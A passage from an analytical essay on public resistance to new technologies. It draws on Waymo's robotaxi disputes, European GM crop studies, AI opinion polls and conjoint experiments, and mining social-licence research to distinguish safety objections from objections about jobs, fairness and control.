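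The ordinance's backers say they will try again. In the same week, the council in neighbouring St Paul asked its planning commission to study possible rules on safety, data-sharing and worker protections. Waymo was still testing in Minneapolis with people behind the wheel and had not begun taking customers. Frey's veto spared the company a rule it could not accept, but it can hardly be called the city's consent, because seven of the twelve council members who voted had supported the rule.

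### The Hunter College report

*War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026) describes how a prominent critic in New York had to publicly change his mind about the safety evidence. The episode comes close to an experiment because of that change.

Sam Schwartz, a former taxi driver who later became New York's traffic commissioner, leads a transport research programme at Hunter College. In July 2026 his team claimed in a report that Waymo's cars were less safe than the city's for-hire vehicles. The team retracted the report after Waymo pointed out significant flaws in the analysis. The revised version, released a few weeks after the original, found that Waymo's cars had 62% fewer crashes causing an injury than the city's for-hire vehicles, and 87% fewer causing a serious injury or death.

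This comparison is a useful addition to the others because, as Schwartz points out, professional drivers crash less per mile than other drivers and so set a higher standard than the average motorist. But Waymo had no driverless service in New York, so its record elsewhere had to be compared with that of drivers working in New York traffic. The comparison therefore cannot show how the cars would perform in Manhattan.

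Schwartz accepted much of the correction. He said he had taken about a dozen Waymo rides and, on a trip to San Francisco with his wife, had "felt completely safe". He now expects driverless cars to become clearly safer than professional drivers eventually. But he still objected that New York might repeat its experience with Uber, which flooded the streets with cars and devastated the yellow cab trade. He also objected that Waymo's good behaviour might not last once ten companies were competing in the city, and asked whether they would all keep to speed limits and stay out of areas closed to cars.

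The worry about later entrants is partly about safety, but Waymo's record doesn't show whether other companies' cars are safe. A city that admits one careful company may find it hard to keep out a careless one, and most of Waymo's competitors do not publish the mileage needed to tell which they are. Schwartz's concern soon looked less hypothetical. In September, Khalifeh (2026) reported in *Are Tesla’s Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* that Tesla had put its Cybercabs on New York's streets without telling the city's transportation department. Tesla apparently broke no rule, because a person sat at the wheel and the department did not count the system as autonomous. Waymo, by contrast, had gone through an extensive approval process to test its cars.

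The worry that robotaxis will eliminate taxi drivers' jobs has little to do with safety, so a low crash rate doesn't address it. Bhairavi Desai, president of the Taxi Workers Alliance, told Nessen that Uber had threatened drivers' working conditions but that robotaxis threatened "the idea of this job at all". She asked what would happen to the drivers and their families.

Schwartz is not a typical New Yorker. He was a leading sceptic before the report came out, and in August he and a co-author published a novel in which terrorists hijack self-driving cars to kill thousands of people. A critic could say that he lost the argument about crashes and found other reasons for a view he already held. Even if that is right, correcting the figures changed what he said about Waymo's safety, but he still worried about letting robotaxis into the city.

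### Three explanations for the resistance

Waymo's difficulties might have any of three causes. People may not know or believe the crash figures. Organised drivers may be blocking something that most people would accept. Or people may accept the figures and object to something else. A company would respond differently to each, so it matters how much of the resistance each explains.

Some evidence suggests that people do not know or believe the figures. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center poll, which Rogelberg cites, 71% of Americans said they would be at least somewhat uncomfortable riding in a self-driving car, and only 5% said they had ever ridden in a driverless one. Support for robotaxis is higher inside service areas, where people can see them operating, than outside (52% versus 34%). We would expect this pattern if resistance came from unfamiliarity.

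But the gap could have other causes. Companies may choose to launch in places that already welcome them. People inside a service area may also support the service because they can use it, whatever they believe about crashes. And 52% is modest for places where people have had the chance to get used to the cars.

Discomfort with riding is also a poor measure of opposition. Someone who would never ride in a robotaxi may be happy to let others do so, while a taxi driver might enjoy the ride and still fight the company. Pew's 71% figure measures widespread unease about riding, which information or experience might reduce, not the share of people who want to keep robotaxis out.

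Some people who doubt the figures also have good reasons. Unions representing rideshare drivers argue that the cars cannot cope with severe weather, road hazards and disrupted traffic. Waymo's data to March 2026 came from Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta, none of which has winters like those in Minneapolis or Boston. A Minnesotan could believe all of Waymo's published figures and still doubt that they apply to icy roads. Resolving that doubt would require evidence from winter driving.

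The power of organised drivers explains why plans failed when they did, which polls cannot explain. A driver who may lose a living has much more reason to turn up to a meeting than a passenger who may get a cheaper ride. Mark Fagan, a transport consultant who teaches at Harvard, described unions as "a pretty substantial voting bloc" when discussing the decision in Massachusetts. In California, by contrast, state agencies have let Waymo operate, and passengers took 1.53 million driverless rides in September 2026, the company's busiest month in the state. Many people evidently accept robotaxis when they can choose to use them.

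But those rides are evidence about passengers, not about the cyclists, pedestrians and drivers around them. Organised drivers don't always win either, since in Minneapolis one mayor was able to stop a majority of the council. Waymo is organised too. *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year Lobbying* (Jefferson, 2026) reports that the two companies spent that sum on lobbying New York officials in the first half of 2026, although an Uber-backed group pushing for changes to car insurance accounted for $12.7 million of it.

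A deeper problem with blaming organised drivers is that it treats them as an obstacle between a company and the public, when they are members of the public who stand to lose more than almost anyone else. Their organisation explains why politicians listen to them, but it doesn't show whether their complaint is fair. Politicians might have ignored an equally fair complaint from people with no union.

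The idea that people accept the safety figures but object to something else best fits the most influential opponents. It fits Schwartz after the retraction, Desai, who asked about drivers' livelihoods, and the labour leaders in Massachusetts, whose reported objections concerned jobs. Under the test from the hospital example, these people would still object if the cars never crashed. Better safety evidence might even strengthen their objections, because safer cars would replace drivers sooner.

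This explanation does not show how many people think this way. Most of the evidence for it comes from public figures with a stake in the outcome, and their public arguments may not reflect their main motives. A union that fears for jobs has good reason to talk about safety, which concerns everyone, just as Waymo has good reason to talk about safety rather than revenue. *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo* (Petersen, 2026) reports that when drivers' unions rallied in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in October, groups warned a city committee about both economic and safety risks. Those warnings do not show which concern mattered most to the groups.

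The three explanations probably work together. A governor loses little by backing away from robotaxis when many voters are uneasy about them, and organised drivers make it risky for her to press on. Waymo could reduce the general unease with evidence from freeways and northern winters, and it should, especially since keeping out a safer car also leads to deaths. But the drivers mainly want to keep earning a living, so to win them over, Waymo or the government would have to offer something other than evidence, such as a share of the gains or a credible route into other work.

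## Finding out what people object to

A developer has to find out what people object to before it can answer them. Waymo, for example, would be answering the wrong complaint if it offered taxi drivers more crash figures. Finding the objection looks easy under the deficit model, in which people object out of ignorance and the remedy is always more information. Supporters of genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe relied on that idea in the 1990s, and researchers then compared it with what members of the public were asking.

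### What Europeans asked about GM crops

A public controversy began when the first cargoes of GM soya and maize reached Europe from the United States. Many of the scientists, companies and officials involved blamed public ignorance. They liked to cite a true-or-false statement from the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's opinion survey, that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes while GM tomatoes do. They often claimed that 70% of the public believed this. In the 1999 survey, 35% believed it, 35% gave the right answer and 30% said they didn't know.

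Marris, Wynne and colleagues (2001) report this in *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe*, a study that the Commission funded. In 1998 and 1999 they recruited 55 groups of ordinary citizens in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the UK, leaving out people who worked in farming or biotechnology where possible. The groups, usually of six to eleven people, held 70 two-hour discussions. In the standard format, the moderator spent the first half hour on food and farming in general, without mentioning GM. The group then heard a short definition and some examples, and near the end, typical arguments from a regulator, a company and an environmental organisation. Participants could therefore raise their own concerns before the researchers suggested any.

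They knew little about genetics and admitted it, but their main concerns did not rest on mistakes about genes. The study lists twelve key questions that they raised, which fall fairly easily under the four kinds of objection:

| Kind of objection | What participants asked about GM crops |
|---|---|
| Harm | Has anyone seriously assessed the risks? What about long-term effects? How did decision-makers allow for what nobody knows? Will the controls work in practice? What is the plan if something goes wrong? Who will answer for it? |
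| Distribution | Why do we need them? Who will benefit? |
| Power | Can regulators stand up to large companies? Why do we have no real choice about buying them? |
| Procedure | Who decided to develop them, and how? Why did nobody tell us before they reached our food? |

Half of the questions concern harm, so participants cared a great deal about safety. But test results could answer only the first two. The other four are about whether companies and regulators will behave responsibly once the tests have missed something. Participants judged this mainly from experience, and often mentioned BSE (mad cow disease) as an example of how such institutions normally behave. They took it for granted that science could not foresee everything and didn't demand zero risk, but they distrusted officials who denied any uncertainty.

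Objections are hard to sort into separate categories because someone who distrusts a regulator has a reason to doubt the safety evidence it has approved. Marris and colleagues criticised officials who blamed objections on ignorance, and also those who classed public concerns as "ethics" and treated them as separate from risk.

The groups were varied but not statistically representative, so we can't infer from them how many Europeans held each concern. The researchers also began with a list of themes to look for, including people's lack of control and their past experience of untrustworthy institutions, which may have made them quicker to notice both. Still, the same arguments came up in all five countries, although the public controversy was much fiercer in some than in others. Marris and colleagues also cite survey research that found no simple relationship between people's knowledge and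 their attitude to GM crops, and some evidence that learning more made people more sceptical or more divided.

### Who answered in GM Nation?

The British government sponsored a national debate, GM Nation?, before deciding whether to allow commercial GM crops. The government promised to consider the public's views alongside those of its expert advisers (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006, *On evaluating the GM Nation?*). The debate was officially meant to show ministers "the nature and spectrum of the public's views" (quoted in Gaskell, 2004, *Science policy and society*).

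The Open University puts the number of local meetings at between 400 and 700. Anyone could fill in a feedback form, and about 37,000 people did. The organisers also set up ten small groups, which met at the beginning and end of the debate and excluded people who already knew a lot about the subject or had taken part in the controversy.

On the debate's feedback forms, 54% of people said they never wanted to see GM crops grown in the UK, and 2% found them acceptable in any circumstances (GMWatch, *Most Britons oppose GM crops*). But when independent evaluators measured opinion, they found only 36% opposed, 13% in support and 39% undecided (GMWatch, *Debates on GM criticised*). They concluded that the debate had overestimated the strength of anti-GM feeling (FoodNavigator, *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report*, 2004). People with strong views are probably more willing to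 attend a meeting or fill in a form.

The forms exaggerated how many people were firmly opposed, but the worries behind the opposition were common. After the debate, the polling company MORI interviewed a national sample of 1,363 people in their homes. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 85% thought too little was known about the long-term effects of GM food on health, and 79% wanted organisations separate from government to regulate it. More than half also agreed that GM crops could benefit people in developing countries.

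The debate's report, which FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003) summarises, found widespread mistrust of government and multinational companies. Many people suspected that ministers had already made up their minds. The report suggested that the general population would want further trials, firm regulation and proof of benefits to society as well as to producers. A company could run the trials, but a study of health effects would not show that ministers were listening.

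### What Americans say about AI

In an October 2026 poll by ABC, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). The poll also asked respondents how great they thought various risks were.

| Possible result of AI's growth | See a high risk | Kind of objection |
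|---|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% | Harm |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% | Distribution |
| People lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% | Power |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% | Distribution |
| Humans become extinct | 33% | Harm |

Safety is among people's largest worries about AI. Hacking ranks first, with majorities of every party and age group seeing a high risk of it. A third of Americans see a high risk of the worst possible harm. A developer who treats safety as settled and talks only about sharing the benefits will miss much of what worries people.

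But the other three worries could all come true even if AI worked perfectly. Some also divide the parties more than others. Majorities of both parties see a high risk of job losses, but 66% of Democrats and only 36% of Republicans see a high risk of greater inequality.

Half of Americans say AI is good for them personally, but 57% think it is bad for society, so at least 7% must hold both views. A company that surveys its customers only about their own experience will miss their concern about society.

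These figures don't show which worries make people oppose AI. Someone can expect job losses and still want the technology, and respondents could rate every risk as high without ranking them. None of the five risks is about how decisions are made, so the answers also don't show how many people resent having had no say.

### Four ways of asking

Polls like this one offer a fixed set of answers, so they are good for counting opinions only if the pollster already knows which ones to ask about. In 1999 the Eurobarometer asked about putting human genes into bacteria to make medicines, with insulin for diabetics as its example. *Biotechnology and the European public*, an analysis of that survey, concluded that Europeans still supported medical uses of biotechnology while increasingly opposing GM food. The people in Marris and colleagues' groups also preferred medical uses, but partly because the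 modified bacteria stayed in a closed facility and made a familiar drug. They might well have rejected a crop that produced a new drug in an open field. A company that read only the poll could have assumed that people would welcome any medical product.

A survey's introduction can also exclude an objection. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) describes a survey that told participants to think about existing AI and its obvious further developments, and to ignore "unrealistic systems that surpass human intelligence". This made the answers easier to compare, but anyone whose main worry was superhuman AI had to leave it out.

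Open questions let people supply their own reasons. When Fox News asked opponents of data centres why they objected, they cited energy and water far more often than dislike of AI, as Alexander (2026) notes in *American opposition to AI grows*. Asking what would change people's minds also helps. In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 people this about five possible uses of AI, such as an AI lawyer or a nutrition planner. How well the system worked, including errors, bias and privacy, came up in 53% of answers, and effects on society, such as job losses, came up in 42%. For AI that would do a professional's job, effects on society came up more often than performance (51% against 46%).

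People who thought that nobody should develop a given system were most often concerned about its effects on society. Good performance may therefore do more to keep existing supporters than to win over opponents. However, the sample was small, and a language model sorted the answers into categories. Its agreement with human coders ranged from moderate to almost perfect.

A third method uses a survey to apply the rough test for objections about harm. Researchers ask people to suppose that the system works well, and see who still objects. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes one such study by Simon Friis and James Riley. They asked 2,357 American adults to rate samples from a list of 940 occupations, first with AI as it was at the time and then with AI that did the job better than a human at lower cost. Support for automation rose from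 30% of occupations to 58%.

That result seriously challenges the idea that evidence of performance cannot win people over. For more than a quarter of occupations, people dropped their opposition once they imagined a better and cheaper machine. But 12% of occupations remained off-limits because people found automating them morally repugnant, according to the study's abstract, which *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reproduces. Clergy, childcare workers and family therapists scored highest for repugnance. That leaves about 30% of occupations where a better machine did not win public support even though people did not regard automation as taboo. The study also asked people only to imagine the improvement, while a real developer has to convince them of it.

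Researchers can also measure principled objections directly. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of opinion on military AI in nine countries, asked people whether they agreed, for example, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms. It separated such principled objections from those that depend on results, such as civilian deaths. Agreement with an absolute statement doesn't prove that nothing would change a person's mind, so the "suppose" question is worth asking as well.

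In the fourth method, a conjoint experiment, researchers show people pairs of imaginary proposals that differ in several features and ask them to choose one. A computer assigns the features at random, so systems with an appeal process are, on average, the same in every other way as systems without one. If people choose the systems with an appeal process more often, the appeal process must be the reason. Researchers can then compare how much each feature affects people's choices without asking anyone to explain them.

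### Experiments that compare safety with control

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) ran such an experiment with 1,919 American job seekers. Each made eight choices between pairs of AI hiring systems that might judge them. The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants, and also differed in who made the decision and what applicants could do about it.

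| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision, with AI's help | 27.2 |
| Rejected applicants can have a human review the decision | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

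Applicants cared a great deal about accuracy, and about as much about having a human decide. Wang and colleagues designed the experiment to test whether people want a human only to catch the machine's mistakes. If so, applicants should value an appeal more when the system makes more errors. But the value they placed on an appeal changed by less than three percentage points across the range of error rates, and the value they placed on human involvement was, if anything, slightly lower at the highest rate. Applicants may want an appeal partly because having one is a form of respect. They may also doubt that appeals work in a company whose system makes so many mistakes, and the experiment cannot rule this out.

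The near-tie between accuracy and human involvement depends on the size of the improvement. Cutting wrongful rejections by 20 percentage points produced a gain of 28.5 points, or about 1.4 for each point of error removed. At that rate, an employer that cut its error rate from 12% to 10% would gain about 3 points, roughly a ninth of what it would gain by having a human decide. Further improvements to an already accurate system may therefore win over few people, even if people care a lot about accuracy.

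Participants had to choose one of the two systems, even if both were bad, and the appeals took none of their time or effort. Outside an experiment, people may put up with a system they consider illegitimate. When asked separately about AI hiring, 7.8% of participants doubted its legitimacy but still intended to apply to employers that use it, so an employer that judged satisfaction by the number of applications would miss their doubts.

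In a much larger experiment, safety mattered more to people than who was in control. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Participants chose between proposals for regulating AI that put safety or innovation first, gave control to government or technology companies, and worked nationally or internationally. Putting safety first made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal, about four times the effect of putting government rather than companies in charge.

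This counts against the claim that the public cares mainly about who holds power. The preference for safety appeared in every country, although in China it was too small to be statistically certain. Preferences about control varied more, and Brazilians slightly favoured self-regulation by companies. But someone who wants safety to come first may not be satisfied by a developer's safety case, and may want a regulator to be able to stop the developer. The proposals did not mention compensation or a say for the people affected, so the experiment could not measure how much those matter.

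Reading about AI's benefits can even make people feel less in control. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) gave about 1,200 people in the UK short descriptions of how officials handle taxes, welfare claims and bail. Those who read about the benefits of using AI trusted the government more than those who read about human officials, but they also felt more strongly that they were losing control over important decisions, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale.

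Other participants read about the same benefits with a warning added. Some read that government might come to depend on AI, others that AI decisions might be hard to challenge, and others that nobody could easily see how AI reached its decisions. Each warning raised the sense of losing control by more than a point and lowered trust below its level for human officials. Participants saw no government reply to the warnings, which may have strengthened their effect. The experiment shows that control matters to people who already know the benefits, but because no group read about an unsafe AI system, it doesn't show whether control matters more than safety.

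None of these three experiments varied who owned the AI system or who profited from it. The evidence on accuracy and control is now fairly good, but we know much less about how people would weigh safety against a fairer share of the gains.

### Two ways to misread the answers

People fit their objections to the forum where they raise them. Suppose a regulator can reject a hospital's AI system only if it is unsafe. A nurse who mainly fears the vendor's growing power cannot object on that ground, so she writes to the regulator about missed heart attacks. The regulator asks for more safety data, which the hospital supplies. The nurse then raises another safety problem, and the hospital's managers decide that nothing will satisfy her.

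Public campaigns can also give a misleading picture of what people object to. Marris and colleagues found that some campaigners against GM food focused on health risks because they believed that consumers cared mostly about themselves. Their campaigns made health look more central than it was in the discussion groups.

The hospital could check by asking the nurse, outside the formal process, what she would do if the heart-attack problem were solved. If she would still object, the managers need to discuss the vendor's contract with her. But they should not assume that her safety complaint was a pretence. She may object on both grounds, and a vendor that nobody can challenge may also be slower to fix errors.

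People can also give a respectable reason for a view that comes from dislike or self-interest. Friis and Riley found that the occupations where the public resists AI tend to pay more, perhaps because people are protecting good jobs. But participants rated many occupations besides their own, so simple self-interest is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Conjoint experiments reduce the problem by letting researchers infer what matters to people from their choices, although choices in a survey have no consequences for the participants.

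People's behavior is also an imperfect check on what they object to. Marris and colleagues point out that people may buy a product and still have deep concerns about it, just as some job seekers apply to employers whose methods they think illegitimate. It is safer to compare several kinds of evidence and look for objections that appear whichever method is used.

An objection may be sound even when it is clearly motivated by self-interest. The nurse may be worried about her own job and still be right about the heart attacks. The hospital can find out only by checking its records.

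## Measuring a social licence: what the mining studies found

Mining researchers have been trying for more than a decade to measure how much each objection affects people's willingness to accept a project. They survey people who live near a mine, or who imagine living near one, about the company, the benefits, the damage and how the company treats them, then work out which answers correlate with acceptance. The results suggest that fair treatment matters, but few of the studies compare it with safety, the comparison an AI developer most needs.

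### Acceptance through trust

*The paths to social licence to operate* (Moffat and Zhang, 2014) presents a model that several later studies build on. The study followed opinion over time in an Australian mining region. Three things affected people's trust in the mining company, and through it their acceptance of the mine: the strain the mine put on social infrastructure such as housing and medical care, the quality of people's contact with the company, and procedural fairness in their dealings with its staff. For example, people who thought the staff treated them fairly trusted the company more, which made them readier to accept the mine.

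The model has two equations, one for each step:

T = a₁I + a₂Q + a₃F + e₁

A = bT + cI + e₂

T is a person's trust in the company, and A is their acceptance of the mine. I is the strain on social infrastructure, Q is the quality of contact, and F is procedural fairness. The e terms cover everything the model leaves out. Moffat and Zhang also considered the amount of contact, which would add a term to the first equation.

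The numbers a₁, a₂, a₃, b and c are *path coefficients*. Each one measures how much an outcome differs between people who differ on one predictor but are alike on the others. Researchers usually express them in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average. If a₂ is 0.3, people who rate contact one standard deviation higher, but are alike on the other predictors, average 0.3 standard deviations higher on trust.

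An *indirect effect* is the product of the coefficients along a route. Contact affects acceptance through trust, so its indirect effect is a₂ × b. This is zero if friendly meetings don't build trust, or if trust doesn't affect whether people want a mine. Strain on infrastructure can also have a *direct effect*, c, because people may resent a crowded clinic however much they trust the company. The total effect of this strain is c + (a₁ × b).

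Kleene (2020), in *On granting a social license to operate*, a master's dissertation, tested the model on 403 people living near a mine in southern Portugal. The coefficient from contact quality to trust was 0.32, and the indirect effect of contact quality on acceptance was 0.18. The coefficient from trust to acceptance must therefore have been about 0.56:

0.32 × 0.56 ≈ 0.18

The survey used scales from 0 to 10. If one resident rated contact with the company two points higher than another did, the model would predict that the first resident's acceptance was only about a third of a point higher. The calculation leaves out roughly half of the sample, because the company had never contacted them.

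The same arithmetic shows that at least one of the dissertation's published figures is wrong. It gives procedural fairness a coefficient of 0.62 on trust and an indirect effect of 0.21, but 0.62 × 0.56 is about 0.35.

Kleene then split trust into trust in the company's integrity and trust in its competence. Procedural fairness had an indirect effect on acceptance of 0.17 through integrity and only 0.03 through competence. Working backwards as before gives a coefficient on acceptance of about 0.4 for trust in integrity and about 0.2 for trust in competence. If this holds elsewhere, it is a problem for a developer who relies on a safety case, which is mainly evidence of competence. But the gap is less certain than it looks, because the simple correlations of the two kinds of trust with acceptance were almost equal, at 0.48 and 0.45, and Kleene counted results as significant at the 10% level,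 where most researchers would require 5%.

A fuller version of the model included residents' opinion of the company's concern for safety in areas such as mine ventilation and the use of explosives. This opinion had no significant effect on either kind of trust. Residents rated the company's concern at 8.4 out of 10 on average, with less variation than in any other answer. Because the ratings varied so little, the analysis could not reveal much about their effect, and the result is not evidence that residents were indifferent to safety.

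Residents who rated the company highly on safety also tended to rate it highly on concern for the environment, which makes the two hard to separate. Concern for the environment had a coefficient of 0.32 on trust in integrity, about twice that of procedural fairness (0.15). Before any adjustment for other answers, acceptance correlated more strongly with safety (0.35) than with procedural fairness (0.26). The Portuguese data therefore do not support the idea that safety is unimportant. The mine was also popular, with only 12% of residents rating their acceptance at 5 or lower.

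### Turning acceptance into a score

Robert Boutilier, one of the consultants behind the pyramid model, built a questionnaire to measure the licence itself. *A Measure of the Social License to Operate* (Boutilier, 2017) describes how he put agree-or-disagree statements to people with a stake in mining and infrastructure projects in various countries over several years. He then used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike, to cut the list repeatedly until 12 statements remained. He checked the measure against qualitative estimates of each project's social licence, and also checked whether it helped to produce strategies that reduced social and political risks to the projects.

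Twelve statements that each person tends to answer similarly give a steady score, which is useful for following one project over time. But choosing statements for this consistency tends to remove any that divide people in an unusual way, such as one that separates those who trust the company from those who want the mine. Someone who thinks the company is honest but does not want a mine at all may be hard to identify from the total score.

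We also can't use the measure to test whether trust produces a social licence, because Boutilier's definition of the licence already emphasises trust and justice. A project with a trusted owner will score well partly by definition. Moffat and Zhang's model avoids this problem by treating trust and acceptance as separate, so one can exist without the other.

### Beyond a single mine

*Understanding the social licence to operate of mining at the national scale* (Zhang, Moffat and colleagues, 2015) applied the same approach to whole countries. The researchers surveyed 5,121 people in Australia, 5,122 in China and 1,598 in Chile about the mining industry in general. Most people in a national sample have never met a mining company's staff, so the survey covered three broader matters: distributional fairness, procedural fairness between the industry and society, and confidence in governance, meaning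 the arrangements for overseeing the industry.

All three affected acceptance both directly and indirectly, through trust. The direct effects mean that trust alone does not explain acceptance. Somebody might believe that a mining company keeps its word and still reject a mine whose profits all leave the region.

The strength of each effect varied between the three countries, so researchers can't use the Australian coefficients to predict opinion in Chile, let alone opinion about software. People in all three countries rated the industry fairly low on all three matters.

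Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the effect of procedural fairness on the social license to operate*, pooled ten studies published between 2008 and 2022. They found that procedural fairness significantly increased communities' acceptance of resource projects. The effect differed between developed and developing countries, but not significantly between mining and other resource industries.

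That last result mildly supports applying the mining research to AI. But with only ten studies split into two groups, a real difference between industries could easily have gone undetected. All ten also concerned projects with a host community, which a data centre has but a chatbot does not.

Pooling studies makes an estimate more precise, but it cannot remove a weakness they share, which is that a survey can't show why people who feel fairly treated are more likely to accept a mine. Feeling fairly treated may lead people to accept it, but people who already want the mine may judge the company's conduct more generously, and some people may rate everything highly. The Portuguese survey found a correlation of 0.55 between trust and acceptance, which doesn't show whether either caused the other. Following people over time, as Moffat and Zhang did, helps show which opinion changed first. To find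 out whether fair treatment causes acceptance, researchers need to change how people are treated and measure whether acceptance changes.

### The CSIRO letter experiment

Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, did this with letters. McCrea, Walton and Measham (2018), in *Stakeholder engagement processes for mining projects*, recruited people from regional areas of five Australian states through an online panel. Each participant read a letter from an invented company, Nortor Mining Corporation, about a mine it wanted to open near an invented town. Participants imagined that they lived there and then answered questions. A computer could have written four letters at random, but the researchers based the first on a real company's letter and added information to it:

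- The basic letter described a small mine, at least 10 km from the nearest home, that would operate for 8 to 10 years. It invited residents to an information session.
- The jobs letter added that independent research predicted 200 to 400 ongoing local jobs.
- The governance letter instead described a committee of five residents, two local councillors or council staff and two company representatives, which would publish its minutes. It also explained the environmental laws that the company had to obey, and how residents could comment on its plans.
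- The combined letter contained everything.

The mine would produce iron ore, coal, coal seam gas or "tech metals" for products such as batteries. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the 16 combinations of four letters and four commodities.

The report gives the sample size as 1,221, but the groups that received the four letters had 280, 280, 281 and 280 members, which add up to 1,121, as do the four commodity groups. The larger figure is probably a typing error. The report also dates the survey to both February 2017 and February 2018. The later date is more likely, because the letters invited residents to a meeting in March 2018.

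The researchers measured the effect of the jobs information by comparing the two letters that contained it with the two that did not, and did the same for the governance information. Each comparison had about 560 people on each side. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means "not sure".

| What participants rated | Without and with jobs information | Without and with governance information |
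|---|---|---|
| Benefits of the mine | 5.0 and 5.2* | No significant effect |
| Distributional fairness | 4.3 and 4.5* | 4.4 and 4.5 |
| Procedural fairness | No significant effect | 4.4 and 4.7* |
| Trust in the company | 4.1 and 4.2 | 4.0 and 4.3* |
| Acceptance of the mine | 4.2 and 4.3 | 4.2 and 4.4* |
| Intention to oppose it | 3.5 and 3.6 | 3.7 and 3.5* |
| Intention to take part | 3.8 and 3.9 | 3.8 and 3.8 |

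*Statistically significant at the 5% level.

Governance information raised trust by 0.3 points and acceptance by 0.2, and lowered people's intention to oppose the mine by 0.2. Jobs information made people expect more benefits and a fairer share of them, but had no significant effect on trust, acceptance or opposition. The results were similar for all four commodities. Because the researchers assigned the letters at random, we can be fairly confident that the governance information caused the changes, which a survey of existing opinions could not show.

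The changes were small. A gain of 0.2 is about 3% of the scale's range, and it left the average participant only slightly on the positive side of "not sure". The commodity made a larger difference, with acceptance averaging 4.49 for iron ore and 3.98 for coal seam gas. But a single letter is a weak form of engagement, and a company that treated residents well for years might achieve more.

The difference between the two kinds of information is also less clear than the main result suggests. One raised average acceptance by 0.2 and the other by 0.1, based on rounded averages. Only one change was statistically significant, but that does not show that the two changes differed significantly from each other. The governance information was also much longer. McCrea and colleagues think its content mattered more than its length, because the combined letter, which was the longest, had no additional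 effect.

To measure acceptance, the researchers asked how far people agreed that they would tolerate, accept, approve of and embrace the mine, then averaged the four answers. An average of 4 could come from somebody who is unsure about all four statements, or from somebody who would tolerate the mine but never embrace it. None of the four statements is about giving permission, so the average doesn't measure consent. A developer who borrows the scale should at least report the four answers separately.

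The letter also described a committee on which residents would hold five of the nine seats. Its stated purpose was dialogue, and it had no power to stop the mine. People accepted the mine more readily after reading about the committee, although they were no keener to take part. They may have valued knowing that some residents would be watching the company. But the company was fictional, so the experiment could measure the effect of promising a committee but not whether the company would listen to it. A real company could get the same effect from a promise it later broke.

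### Why jobs mattered in the model but not in the letters

McCrea and colleagues also used everyone's answers to build a path model. Perceived benefits, perceived damage, trust in the company and distributional fairness directly predicted acceptance of the mine. Governance and procedural fairness predicted it indirectly, mainly through trust. Counting both direct and indirect effects, perceived benefits were the best predictor, largely because people who expected more benefits also thought they would be fairly shared. This appears to contradict the finding that information about jobs did not significantly increase acceptance.

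The simplest explanation is that the letter barely changed how people rated the benefits, from 5.0 without the jobs information to 5.2 with it. Even if each extra point of perceived benefit raised acceptance by a full point, acceptance would have risen by only 0.2. If each point raised it by half a point, the rise would have been 0.1, which is what the researchers observed, although chance could also explain a change that small. McCrea and colleagues suggest that 200 to 400 jobs was a modest offer, and that the governance promises were stronger.

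The model may also overstate how much benefits matter. People who already like mining may assume that a mine will bring jobs, and people who dislike it may doubt any figure the company gives. Perceived benefits and acceptance would then be correlated even if more jobs persuaded nobody.

Both explanations are probably partly right, and a company would be unwise to conclude that residents don't care about jobs. The experiment tested the effect of one paragraph about jobs, while the model shows which opinions people tend to hold together. The model fits the data well, accounting for 71% of the variation in acceptance and 79% of the variation in trust, partly because some of the survey questions were similar. One set asked whether the company was open, honest and transparent, another asked whether people could trust it to do the right thing, and few people would answer yes to one and no to the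 other.

### Comparing fair procedure with safety

The CSIRO experiment can't show that people care more about governance than about safety, because it didn't test information about avoiding harm in any of its letters. McCrea and colleagues list this as a question for future research, and note that earlier studies found that worries about damage substantially influence acceptance. Their own model linked opposition to a mine more closely with the damage people expected than with the benefits.

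The governance letter also offered some reassurance about safety, including compulsory environmental conditions, heavy penalties for breaking them, and a plan for dealing with the mine's impacts. Participants may therefore have warmed to the mine because residents would sit on a committee, or because a regulator would punish pollution. The letter did not significantly change how much damage people expected, which counts somewhat against the second explanation. Still, people might expect the same damage and feel better because someone would have to answer for it.

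A direct test would vary the two kinds of information separately. The hospital could prepare four versions of a letter about its AI system. One would give only basic facts, one would add the trial results, one would instead describe a patients' panel with the power to suspend the system, and one would include both. If the trial results raised acceptance as much as the panel did, the board would have good reason to publish more safety evidence. If they raised it only among patients who had also read about the panel, the board would learn that people wanted someone they trusted to check the evidence.

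The closest mining study to this comes from Peru. In *What procedures matter to social acceptance of mining?*, Okada (2024) ran a conjoint experiment like the one on AI hiring. Okada visited households in four regions where people have experience of mines and asked them about imaginary projects. The projects varied in how the company and government had consulted people, what benefits the mine would bring and what environmental risk it posed.

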